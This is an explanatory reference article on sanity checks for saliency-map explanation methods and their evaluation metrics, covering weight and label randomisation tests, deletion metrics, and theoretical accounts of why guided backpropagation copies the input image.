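# Evaluating explanations and evaluating explanation metrics: two kinds of sanity check for interpretability

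## The explanation and the score: what each kind of check tests

Sanity checks in interpretability research are quick tests of whether a tool for explaining machine-learning models could be working at all. Such tools exist because people can't see why a model gives a particular output just by looking at its numbers. A neural network that labels photographs, for example, computes each label from millions of numerical weights. An explanation method takes a model, and usually an input, and returns an explanation of what the model computes. For image models, the explanation is often a saliency map, which scores each pixel's importance to the output. A metric scores how good an explanation is.

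Two papers introduced the kinds of check that this reference covers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether explanations depend on the model. They compared a trained network's saliency maps with maps of the same network after they had randomised its weights, and found that some popular methods returned almost the same picture. Inspired by this work, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested the scores that researchers use to rank the maps. Their paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examines whether those scores are related to the quality of the explanation. On the one image classifier they studied, the ranking changed with small details of how they computed the score.

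From here on, "method check" means a test of whether an explanation method's output depends on the model as it should, and "metric check" means a test of whether a metric's scores depend on explanation quality as they should.

### From model to explanation to score

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, write the whole process as a chain of three functions, each of which takes in the ones before it:

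- The model: f(x; θ) = ŷ. The model f, with weights θ, turns an input x into a prediction ŷ.
- The explanation method: Φ(x, f, ŷ; λ) = ê. The method Φ, with settings λ, takes the input, the model and the prediction and returns an explanation ê, with one number per input feature.
- The metric: Ψ(Φ, x, f, ŷ; τ) = q̂. The metric Ψ, with settings τ, returns a single number q̂ for the quality of the explanation.

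A method check tests the link from f to Φ. The tester changes the model, for instance by drawing new random weights θ, keeps the input and method fixed, and checks whether ê changes. This requires a measure of how similar two explanations are, but no judgement of which is better. A metric check tests the link from Φ to Ψ. The tester varies the explanations, or the settings τ, and checks whether q̂ changes with the factors that should affect it and not with others.

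Checking the metric matters in practice because metrics with the same name can give contradictory results. Hedström and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, explained it with three well-known methods, and scored the results with two metrics meant to measure agreement with the model. The gradient, the simplest saliency method, came first under one metric and last under the other.

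### Gradients as saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought gradient maps to deep image networks. They started from a linear model, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, S(I) = w·I + b. The size of a pixel's weight in such a model is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any particular image I₀, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels at I₀. The saliency of a pixel is the absolute value of its derivative. Colour images have three derivatives per pixel, so they used the largest absolute value. One backward pass through the network, which is also used in training, produces the whole map.

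A high value marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) objected in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that this does not yet explain the decision. The derivatives show which changes would make a picture more or less car-like, whereas a user usually wants to know which parts of the picture are evidence for a car. Other methods are meant to come closer to that. Some multiply the gradient by the pixel's own value (gradient×input), some average gradients over several versions of the image, and some cover up patches and record how the score changes. These methods can produce different maps for the same image and network, so users have to choose among them.

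### Judging a map without the right answer

The obvious way to choose between maps is to look at them and take the one that makes sense. In the same spirit, but more systematically, Simonyan and colleagues converted their maps into boxes around objects and entered a localisation contest, reaching an error rate of 46.4% with a network trained without boxes. This result is good evidence that the maps help to find objects, but weaker evidence that they explain the network, because the test assumes that the network relies on the object. If a network recognises ships by the water around them, a correct map would highlight the water and score badly against a box drawn around the ship. For this reason, *RISE* (2018), which introduced a saliency method and two metrics, rejects human-drawn boxes as a test of explanations.

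People who judge explanations by eye have the same trouble. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that when a map highlights something odd, the viewer cannot tell whether the method has failed or the model really does rely on something odd. A sensible-looking map can also mislead, because a faulty method can produce one for a faulty model. The viewer lacks the ground truth, meaning the correct explanation. Somebody can supply the ground truth for an image label by looking at the photograph and writing down "ship", but for an explanation it would take an account of what the network computes, which is what the explanation method was supposed to provide.

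Artificial datasets only partly solve the problem of missing ground truth. A designer can build images in which one known patch determines the label, but the network may have learnt to use another feature that correlates with it. Hedström and colleagues conclude that true ground truth would require perfect knowledge of the model. Tomsett and colleagues tried to create ground truth using generated images like those in tests of human visual reasoning. They could do so only for very simple models, and the results did not predict well what they then saw on a more complex one.

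Mathematical axioms alone also can't show whether an explanation method is good. Several authors have proposed axioms that a good method should satisfy, for example that two networks which compute the same function should get the same explanation. But Tomsett and colleagues note that a map which gives every pixel an equal value satisfies three of these axioms and is useless.

The property researchers want in an explanation is faithfulness, which is how well it agrees with what the model computes. Many papers, including one by Tomsett and colleagues, call this fidelity. It differs from plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with what a person expects. In the ship example, the faithful map is the implausible one.

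### Deletion metrics

Deletion metrics are meant to measure faithfulness without ground truth, by running the model again on damaged inputs. An evaluator ranks the pixels by the importance the map gives them, then replaces them in batches, starting with the highest-ranked, with something uninformative such as black or grey. After each batch, the evaluator records the model's score for the class. If the map has picked out the pixels the model relies on, the score should fall quickly.

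The idea began with black-and-white images, where removing a pixel meant flipping it. Samek and colleagues extended it to colour images and to regions of pixels, in a paper on what makes a heatmap good. *RISE* gave the name "deletion" to the version that plots the class probability against the share of pixels removed and reports the area under the curve, where a small area is good. Its companion, "insertion", starts from an empty image and adds the most important pixels first, so a quick rise in the class probability is good.

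Metrics of this sort are still in common use, and not only for photographs. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), a framework for explaining models of brain-wave recordings, masks channels or stretches of time in the order of importance given by the explanation and measures how the model's confidence falls. It also masks them in random order and reports how much further confidence falls with the explanation's order. This comparison is sensible because any damage to the input may lower the model's confidence.

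None of these procedures can delete a pixel, because a network takes an input of fixed size. They have to replace the pixel with some value, which the person computing the metric chooses.

### A model with two features

A small example shows how much depends on that decision. Let the model be f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ and the input (1, 1), so the output is 4. Explanation A is the gradient, which for a linear model is the weights, (3, 1), so it ranks x₁ first. Explanation B multiplies each feature's value by its position in the list, which gives (1, 2), so it ranks x₂ first. B is computed from the input without using the model.

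In its simplest form, the deletion metric removes the top-ranked feature and records the drop in the output. If removal means setting the feature to zero, A's choice lowers the output from 4 to 1 and B's lowers it from 4 to 3. The drops are 3 and 1, so A scores higher, as it should.

Setting a feature to its average over the dataset is an equally common choice. Suppose the average input is (1, 0). A's top feature, x₁, already has its average value, so the replacement changes nothing and the drop is 0. B's top feature goes from 1 to 0, and the drop is 1. B now scores higher, although the model, the input and both explanations have not changed.

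In a linear model, replacing the value xᵢ by rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). The metric rewards whichever explanation ranks the largest such product first, so the tester's choice of r can reverse the result. Neither zero nor the average is simply the right or wrong choice, because they test different things. With zero, the metric measures which feature contributes most to the output of 4. With the average, it measures which feature accounts for the difference between this output and that of a typical input, which is 3. All of that difference comes from x₂, so B is right about it, though only by accident. Even in a fully transparent model, then, which explanation is correct depends on what one wants explained.

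A method check instead tests whether an explanation depends on the model. If the model's weights change to (−1, 2), A also becomes (−1, 2), but B is still (1, 2) because it doesn't depend on the model. B therefore fails, whatever replacement value is chosen. Adebayo and colleagues motivate their test in the same way, using a linear function of two inputs. The gradient of such a function is its weights, so new weights must give a new explanation.

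The deletion metric, applied to the new model alone, would not have revealed the problem with B. Both explanations now rank x₂ first, and removing x₂ lowers the output by 2 whether it is replaced with zero or with the average. A metric scores only the explanation it is given, and B's explanation of this model happens to rank the right feature first.

The method check can also miss errors. Suppose a third explanation, C, gives the weights in the wrong order, which is (1, 3) for the original model. C passes the method check because it changes when the weights change, but it is wrong about which feature has the larger weight. The deletion metric with zero detects this error.

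| | A: the weights | B: the input alone | C: the weights, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of f = 3x₁ + x₂ | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Drop when zero replaces the top feature | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Drop when the average replaces it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Explanation after the weights become (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |

A method check can thus rule out an explanation method, but it cannot measure how good the remaining methods are. That requires a metric, and the middle rows of the table show why the metric needs checking too.

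### Reliability and validity

To evaluate metrics, Tomsett and colleagues borrowed two terms from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. Reliability is how consistent repeated measurements are across conditions that should not affect them. Validity is whether a measurement captures the property it is meant to. A valid metric has to be reliable, but a metric can be reliable without being valid. For example, counting the dark pixels in a saliency map would give the same number every time but would not measure faithfulness.

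A direct test of a metric's validity would compare its scores with the true quality of the explanations, which requires ground truth. Reliability can be tested without ground truth, by computing the scores again under altered conditions and comparing them. Tomsett and colleagues therefore tested reliability and stated that they could not test validity.

It can be unclear which conditions should not matter. If we treat the replacement value in the two-feature example as an implementation detail, the metric is unreliable. If we instead treat zero and the average as defining two different metrics with the same name, each may be reliable, and the open question is which one is valid for the purpose.

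The problem also arises outside toy models. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved that for linear models in general, the replacement determines which explanation method scores best. When the tester replaces a feature with zero, gradient×input is among the methods with the best possible deletion score. When the tester instead adds uniform random noise to the feature, its original value no longer affects the size of the change, and the plain gradient is among the best methods. They also scored more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs with a standard image network, and the deletion ranking again depended heavily on the replacement.

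They also looked for a safe replacement, one that removes the information in the pixels and leaves an image that is not too unlike the network's training images. The second requirement matters because a network's confidence may drop on a half-blacked-out photograph just because the image is unusual, even if the missing pixels were unimportant. None of the existing replacements they tested met both requirements, and those that removed more information produced more unusual images.

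A metric can also favour a method just because the two work the same way. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) compares four methods that estimate how much each column of a database matters to a prediction. Three of them remove columns by the same rule as the metric that scores them, and their scores are nearly the same. The fourth uses a different rule, and its scores differ markedly. The scores alone cannot be used to separate the effect of the shared rule from a difference in faithfulness.

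### One word, several measurements

Designing a metric involves choosing a definition of faithfulness as well as replacement values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that give each feature a number, lists several non-equivalent definitions in current use. Two are common for text. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score after someone deletes the words the explanation selects, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only the selected words remain, and a small drop is good.

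Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree about which explanation is better. Suppose a classifier of product reviews adds 0.6 to its score if the text contains "superb" or "excellent" or both, and 0.2 if it contains "cheap". A review with all three words scores 0.8. An explanation that selects "superb" has a comprehensiveness of 0, because "excellent" still adds the 0.6 when "superb" is removed, and a sufficiency of 0.2. An explanation that selects "cheap" has a comprehensiveness of 0.2 and a sufficiency of 0.6. Since higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, comprehensiveness favors "cheap" and sufficiency favors "superb".

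Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals are possible between any two of three established criteria: comprehensiveness, sufficiency, and infidelity, which is the squared error in using the explanation to predict how the score will change. They attribute this to faithfulness being incompletely specified, rather than to measurement error. Faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate about the model, but they argue that a list of important words has no definite meaning. It may mean that the prediction depends on these words, or that these words would be enough for it, and each reading needs its own metric.

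This is a persuasive account of the review example, where both metrics work exactly as defined, but metric checks are still needed. Someone who has chosen comprehensiveness still has to decide what to replace a deleted word with and find out whether the resulting scores are stable.

### The number of metrics in use

Dembinsky and colleagues systematically reviewed metrics that a computer can calculate without human judges. Of the 1,459 papers they assessed, 362 proposed a metric or a new variant of one. They merged the resulting metrics, more than 400 in total, into 41 groups by what the metrics do. Of these groups, 18 are directly about faithfulness and another three partly so. The group that contains the deletion metrics draws on 75 papers, while eight groups rest on a single paper each. Few of the metrics come with a threshold for separating good explanations from bad ones, and the reviewers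 found no agreement on which metric to use when.

With so many metrics available, a developer who wants a new explanation method to look good can probably find one that gives it a high score, and a careful user has little basis for choosing a better metric.

The review also does not keep the two kinds of check separate. Its 41 groups include the two tests of Adebayo and colleagues, one with randomised weights and one with randomised training labels, which it classes as metrics of faithfulness alongside deletion. Tomsett and colleagues had insisted that these tests were not metrics. Both descriptions are defensible. Adebayo and colleagues framed the test as a reason to reject a method whose output stays the same when it ought to change. But deciding whether two maps are "the same" requires computing a similarity, and once researchers report that similarity as a score and rank methods by it,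 the method check has become a metric, with its own settings, and needs checking like any other.

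## Checking methods by randomising the model or its labels

In the two-feature example, changing the weights exposed an explanation that did not depend on the model. Adebayo and colleagues applied the same idea to deep image networks. Everything a network has learnt is in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers removes it. If a method returns the same map before and after, the map cannot depend on what the network learnt.

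The design comes from randomisation tests in statistics, which compare a real result with results from deliberately scrambled data. What to scramble depends on what the user needs. Someone debugging a network needs maps that depend on its weights, while someone studying how CT scans relate to diagnoses needs maps that depend on that relation. A map that stays the same after the diagnoses are shuffled explains nothing about the relation. Adebayo and colleagues therefore built two tests: a model parameter randomisation test, which replaces the weights, and a data randomisation test, which retrains the network on shuffled labels.

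*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), a shorter paper by four of the same authors, had already reported that networks with random weights can produce much the same maps as trained ones. They conjectured that the maps mostly reflect low-level features, which depend heavily on the network's architecture even before training.

### The methods under test

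Adebayo and colleagues tested seven main methods. In the formulas below, x is the image and S(x) is the network's score for a class.

- **Gradient:** ∂S/∂x.
- **Gradient×input:** x · ∂S/∂x.
- **Integrated gradients:** (x − x̄) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα. The baseline x̄ is an image that stands for the absence of features, usually a black one. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image, then multiplies it by the difference between the two.
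- **SmoothGrad:** the average of the maps for many noisy copies of the image. It can be combined with any of the other methods.
- **Guided backpropagation:** the gradient with one change to the backward pass. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Whenever the backward pass goes through such a unit, guided backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero.
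- **GradCAM:** a coarse map computed from the last convolutional layer, whose channels record roughly where in the image each feature occurs. The method weights each channel by its average gradient, adds the channels up and keeps the positive part.
- **Guided GradCAM:** the GradCAM map multiplied, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map.

Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM were popular partly because their maps look good. The plain gradient usually looks like noise loosely concentrated around the object, whereas guided backpropagation shows the object in crisp lines.

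### Measuring whether a map has changed

The researchers compared the maps by eye and with four measures of similarity. Two are rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels by importance in the two maps. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means unrelated orders. One rank correlation keeps the signs of the importance values, so that evidence for the class and evidence against it are at opposite ends of the ranking, and the other uses absolute values. For photographs, they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and a correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which describe the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

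A similarity of 0.5 means little without a baseline from unrelated maps. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise, and all four similarity measures were very close to zero.

### Randomising the weights

They tested Inception v3, a deep network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST). The smaller ones were a convolutional network and a multi-layer perceptron, which has no convolutions.

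The cascading version of the test starts by randomising the top layer, which produces the class scores, and computing the maps again. It then randomises the next layer down as well, and so on until no learnt weights are left. For Inception v3 this took 17 steps. Going from the top down is informative because the first step already ruins the network's predictions, while the lower layers keep their learnt edge and texture detectors. A map that explains the prediction should therefore change early in the cascade.

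The gradient and GradCAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM showed no change on any network, however many layers were randomised. GradCAM's pass is less clear-cut, because on Inception v3 its SSIM values were at the top of the range, grouped with those of the two failing methods. By that measure alone, GradCAM would have looked just as insensitive.

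The researchers also randomised one layer at a time and left the others as they were, to find out which layers each map depends on. The results matched those of the cascade. The maps of guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM stayed almost the same whichever layer they randomised.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt et al., 2019) reports that part of that result was due to a bug in the original code, which kept the maps of these two methods identical when the randomisation reached the early layers. Guided backpropagation does depend on the early layers, but it ignores the later ones. This is still enough to fail the test, because a network cannot classify anything without trained later layers.

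### When the picture and the number disagree

The results for gradient×input and integrated gradients were mixed. Randomising several blocks of Inception v3 left the outline of a bird recognisable in their maps. SSIM, HOG similarity and the rank correlation of absolute values also stayed high, but the rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

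Multiplication by the input explains this. In a strip of eight pixels, four black (0) and four white (1), gradient×input is 0 at the black pixels for any network. The gradients at the white pixels might be (1, 1, −1, −1) in the trained network and (1, −1, 1, −1) in the randomised one. In absolute values, both maps are then (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1), which is the input, and their rank correlation is 1. With the signs kept, the rank correlation is 0.

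Adebayo and colleagues did the same with whole images, multiplying them by random vectors in place of gradients. The input's structure dominated the product, especially for images that are mostly zeros, such as handwritten digits. These two methods therefore depend on the weights mainly through the signs. A user who looks only at where the map is bright learns very little about the network, because the brightness mostly reflects the image.

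### Training on shuffled labels

For the data randomisation test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images instead of randomising the network's weights. They trained each of the smaller networks until it predicted the shuffled label for more than 95% of those images. Because the labels were now unrelated to the images, a network could reach this accuracy only by memorising the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images for both.

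The gradient and its SmoothGrad version changed substantially, and the GradCAM maps became more disconnected. Gradient×input and integrated gradients again changed mostly in sign, and the shape of the digit stayed clear. Guided backpropagation did change visibly here, but for a handwritten 0 it still gave positive importance to most of the digit. Someone shown only this map could easily take it for a sensible explanation, although the network could recognise only the 0s it had memorised.

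The two tests detect different faults. A method could respond to the weights and still give similar maps for any trained network, for example because training on any labels produces similar edge detectors in the lower layers. Only the label test would reveal this. The label test also takes longer because it requires training another network, whereas randomising weights takes almost no time.

### The comparison with an edge detector

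An edge detector is a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, using no network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps from Inception v3 and found that some methods produced strikingly similar images. Measured by SSIM, guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar, and these were also the methods whose maps hardly changed under randomisation.

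This comparison explains how such methods became popular. A bird's edges are mostly where people would expect the evidence for "bird" to be, so a viewer who knows that the network answered "bird" tends to read the outline as the reason for the answer. But an edge detector would draw the same outline if the network had answered "bus".

The researchers also showed how edges get into a map, using a network with a single 3×3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel is then the sum of the filter weights for neighbouring positions where the filter's response is positive. In an evenly coloured area, the response is the same at all neighbouring positions, so every pixel gets the same value. Near an edge, the response may be positive at some positions and negative at others, so the values differ and the edge shows up in the map. This happens even if the filter is random,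 and with the plain gradient too. Visible edges therefore don't prove that the method is faulty. The network may also be relying on them, and one has to change the network to find out.

### Why guided backpropagation recovers the input

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what guided backpropagation computes. The core of their argument works for a network with one hidden layer, whose class score is

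S(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ · ReLU(wᵢ·x).

Here wᵢ is the vector of weights from the image to hidden unit i, and vᵢ is the weight from that unit to the class score. A unit is active if wᵢ·x is positive. The two maps are then:

- gradient: the sum of vᵢwᵢ over the active units
- guided backpropagation: the sum of max(vᵢ, 0)wᵢ over the active units

Because wᵢ·x is positive for every active unit, each weight vector in the sum points at least slightly in the direction of x. If all the weights are random and there are enough units, the components in other directions cancel out. In the gradient, the components along x also cancel out, because about half of the vᵢ are negative, and only noise remains. Guided backpropagation removes the terms with negative vᵢ, so the components along x add up and the result is approximately a multiple of x. The map is therefore a copy of the input image, and is the same for every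 class.

Nie and colleagues proved this for a network with one convolutional layer and normally distributed random weights, in the limit of many filters. Convolution matters because each filter covers only a small patch, and reconstructing a small patch takes far fewer random vectors than reconstructing a whole image. They estimate that about a thousand 3×3×3 filters are enough for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, guided backpropagation gave only noise. Even with a smaller image and 70,000 units, it gave a worse picture than it did in a convolutional network with 64 filters.

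The proof does not apply directly to trained networks, whose weights are not random, and the recovery there is only partial. Filters in the first layer typically respond to edges, so patches without edges activate nothing and do not appear in the map. Later convolutional layers remove more patches. Guided backpropagation therefore shows a clean object on an empty background for a trained network, but the whole picture in detail for a random one.

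To find out which layers do this filtering, Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into part of VGG-16, another standard image network, and left the rest random. With the convolutional layers trained, the map looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers after them were trained or random. Randomising only the first convolutional layer of the trained network made the map blurry. These results agree with the correction by Sixt and colleagues that the map depends on the early weights but hardly at all on the layers that turn features into a decision.

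Another of their experiments changed the model's decision without changing its weights. They altered a photograph of a panda too slightly to matter to a person, but enough to make VGG-16 classify it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same, as one would expect from a method that copies parts of the image.

### Other methods with the same fault

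Guided backpropagation belongs to a family of methods that modify the rules of the backward pass. *When Explanations Lie* examines eight of them, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and deep Taylor decomposition. Sixt and colleagues found that, for every method except DeepLIFT, the maps did not depend on the later layers' weights.

For several of these methods, the reason is that a long product of matrices without negative entries tends towards rank 1, so it turns every starting vector in the same direction. One common rule in LRP, for example, starts from the class score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, counting only positive contributions, which amounts to multiplying by such a matrix at each layer.

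A small example shows how fast this can happen. Each layer replaces the vector (a, b) with (2a + b, a + 2b), and two classes start from the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). After one layer the vectors are (2, 1) and (1, 2), after two they are (5, 4) and (4, 5), and after three they are (14, 13) and (13, 14). The last two point in almost the same direction, so the final map is nearly the same for both classes. New positive weights in the top layers would also make little difference, because the layers below turn any positive starting vector towards the same direction.

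Guided backpropagation does not fit this account neatly, since it keeps negative weights and removes only negative gradients. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer a theory that covers both kinds of method. They show that guided backpropagation, LRP and two related methods all discard terms that point away from the input to a layer. This brings the result at each layer closer to that layer's input, and the alignment carries over to the layer below. The theory requires weights that favour no direction, but they need not be normally distributed.

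They tested this on VGG-16 with three kinds of random weights. Weights drawn evenly from a ring, which favour no direction, gave maps about as close to the input as normally distributed weights did. Weights drawn evenly from a square, which favour its corners, gave maps that matched the input significantly less well. Nie and colleagues' theorem assumes normal weights and does not predict this difference between the ring and the square.

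In a further experiment, Zheng and colleagues deleted most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomising them, keeping, for example, only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer. The maps lost much of their content, which Zheng and colleagues take as evidence against the claim that the upper layers never matter. This result is less damaging to the rank-1 argument than they suggest, because that argument applies only to layers that mix their inputs, and a matrix of almost all zeros may not mix them. But the experiment does show that maps can be insensitive to randomisation and still depend on the weights, because random weights happen to preserve the process that copies the input.

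Zheng and colleagues also defend the maps. They think the maps show which input information a network uses, rather than a score for each pixel. In their example of a bird on a branch, the trained network's maps lost the leaves and branches but kept the bird's edges. Showing what information a network uses is a reasonable purpose for such maps, but a more modest one than explaining why the network chose one class over another.

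### The same tests on object detectors

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) extended the tests from classifiers to object detectors, which also draw a box around each object, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. They used three detectors (Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0) and four methods: guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, and a SmoothGrad version of each. For the weight test, they scored saliency maps for 15 images by eye on six criteria, such as whether the randomised detector's map looked like the output of an edge detector and whether its texture had changed. A higher score meant greater sensitivity to the weights.

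All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, integrated gradients and its SmoothGrad version both scored 5, while guided backpropagation and its SmoothGrad version both scored 1. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the method.

The theory of guided backpropagation explains at least part of this. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, where guided backpropagation would remove negative gradients, so the method behaves like the plain gradient. Its high score there is therefore not evidence for the modified rule. With Faster R-CNN, the maps of the randomised detector contained a checkerboard pattern, which raised the SSIM between the maps even though the pattern had moved across the image. Maps can therefore score as similar because they share an artefact of the architecture.

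The paper's verdicts are inconsistent. In discussing the weight test, it passes all the methods because the highlighted pixels, the texture and the SSIM all changed. It concludes that only EfficientDet-D0 gives explanations that pass both tests, but the label test it describes used only an SSD detector, trained on sonar images of marine debris, and no method failed it. The study relied on 15 images and scores given by eye, so it is better evidence that results from one architecture may not transfer to another than for any ranking of detectors.

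### What a pass means

Passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient. Explanation C in the two-feature example changed with the weights and was still wrong. A more extreme case is a method that uses the network's weights to seed a random-number generator and returns the resulting noise as its map. Any change to the weights produces completely different noise, so the method passes both tests even though its maps are worthless. Its maps would even change more than the gradient's, so the amount of change can't measure quality. The gradient also passes, but that doesn't show that a derivative answers the user's question.

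A failure is more informative than a pass, but what it implies also depends on what the explanation is for. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the failing methods are unsuitable for tasks that depend on the model or its training data, such as debugging. They allowed that a map that ignores the weights might still contain information about the architecture. The 2026 survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still uses guided backpropagation as the example of a method that fails, and traces the failure to the modified backward pass. Theory and experiment support each other in that case, but a failure is harder to interpret when no such theory exists. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, warns that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the combination of method, model and task, and Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of task confounded the original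 experiments.

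## Whether the randomisation test measures what it claims to

To apply the randomisation test, someone has to decide how different two maps must be to count as changed. Researchers usually do this with a similarity score,

q = ρ(e, ê),

where e is the map from the trained network, ê is the map from the randomised one, and ρ is a similarity measure such as SSIM. A low q counts as a good result. Later papers call the test MPRT, for model parameter randomisation test.

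Like a deletion score, q depends on the tester's choices. The tester chooses ρ, the network, the images, the order in which to randomise the layers, and whether to keep the signs of the importance values. From 2018 on, several groups of researchers showed that such choices can decide whether a method passes.

### Black pixels and the input multiplier

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, defended the method in *A Note About*. They were replying to the shorter of the two 2018 papers, which had reported that integrated gradients gave much the same map for a trained and a random network. They examined this result for handwritten digits, where nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image are black. With a black baseline, the method's multiplier, x − x̄, is zero at every black pixel, so these pixels get a value of zero regardless of the network. The shorter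 paper had also taken absolute values before computing the rank correlation, which puts all these zeros at the bottom of both rankings.

This has a large effect on the correlation. If two long lists have zeros in the same positions, making up a proportion k of each list, and their other values are positive and unrelated, their rank correlation is about 3k/(1 + k + k²). That is 0.86 for k = 0.5 and 0.98 for k = 0.8. Two networks with nothing in common would therefore get a similarity close to 1 on digit images.

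When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as they randomised the output layer, and then stayed there. They traced the remaining 0.4 to the multiplier too, because multiplying a digit by two different random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.424. When they kept the signs, the correlation over all pixels fell to zero. They also pointed out that the values from integrated gradients add up to the difference in class score between the image and the baseline. This total shrank towards zero as they randomised the network, but the change wasn't visible in the pictures because the usual display stretches every map to full brightness.

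The longer paper by Adebayo and colleagues also reports that the signed correlation falls to zero. They did not concede the point about the total, arguing that such a property usually cannot be visualised and so does not affect how people perceive the maps. The two sides disagree less about the results than about whether to compare the numbers the method returns, which depend on the network, or the picture people usually see, which barely does. Sundararajan and Taly accept that people use the pictures and do not claim that the method is trustworthy.

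Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured the effect of the multiplier on photographs by computing integrated gradients for an Inception network with and without (x − x̄), while randomising the layers from the top down. The maps kept the structure of the image when the multiplier was included, but looked random from the third layer on when it was removed. SSIM was about half as high without the multiplier as with it, but the rank correlation was near zero in both cases from the first step.

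The outcome was different again for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify sentences about films as positive or negative. BERT represents each word by a long list of numbers, and they summed the importance values over that list to get one score per word. Positive and negative values cancel in the sum, which removes most of the pattern that the multiplier introduces. Both versions of integrated gradients then changed when they randomised the weights, with a median similarity close to zero.

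Whether the multiplier is a fault depends on the purpose of the map. In a linear model, a feature with value zero contributes nothing to the output under any weights, so a correct map of contributions must be zero there both before and after randomisation. If the test counts all similarity between the two maps against a method, it penalises this method for those correct zeros.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured infidelity, where a low score is good, for ten images. For integrated gradients, it rose from 2.8 in the trained network to more than 12 million after they randomised the top few blocks. They think random weights make the network's function less smooth, so the integral in the method's formula becomes harder to approximate. A map may then change partly because the calculation has become inaccurate, and the randomisation test counts this change in the method's favour.

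### Images with only one object

In a picture of a handwritten 7 on a black background, the 7 is the only thing to highlight. A network trained to read digits should rely on it, and a random network may also respond mainly to it. Correct maps of the two networks can therefore look alike, and a method that produces these correct maps will fail the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that ImageNet photographs, which often show a single centred object, could have the same effect.

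They describe the problem in terms of causal inference. The task determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines which images the tester uses. It is therefore a confounder, a common cause that can distort the apparent effect of the model on the map. To remove the distortion, one compares the trained network Mₜ with a random network M′ separately for each task t, and then averages over the tasks to which the image x could belong:

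Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x).

Here S is the saliency map. The 2018 experiments included only standard tasks in this sum. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial tasks for which a trained network should not simply respond to the whole object:

- In half of the digit images they deleted the bottom half, and they trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit image. One network learnt to name the addition and another learnt to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
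- They put two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 network to name the one from a fixed group of five classes. It reached an accuracy of about 77%.

On all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for the trained and the random network. The plain gradient did the same on the two tasks with several objects. In the espresso example, the trained network's maps covered only the espresso, while the random network's maps covered both photographs. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation, and that it may be so easy to pass that it isn't very useful.

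The evidence consists of example maps for two methods, without similarity scores, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the weights. It doesn't conflict with the finding by Nie and colleagues that the guided map hardly depends on the layers that make the decision, because Yona and Greenfeld's networks differed throughout, not only in those layers. Fine-tuning normally changes the convolutional layers as well.

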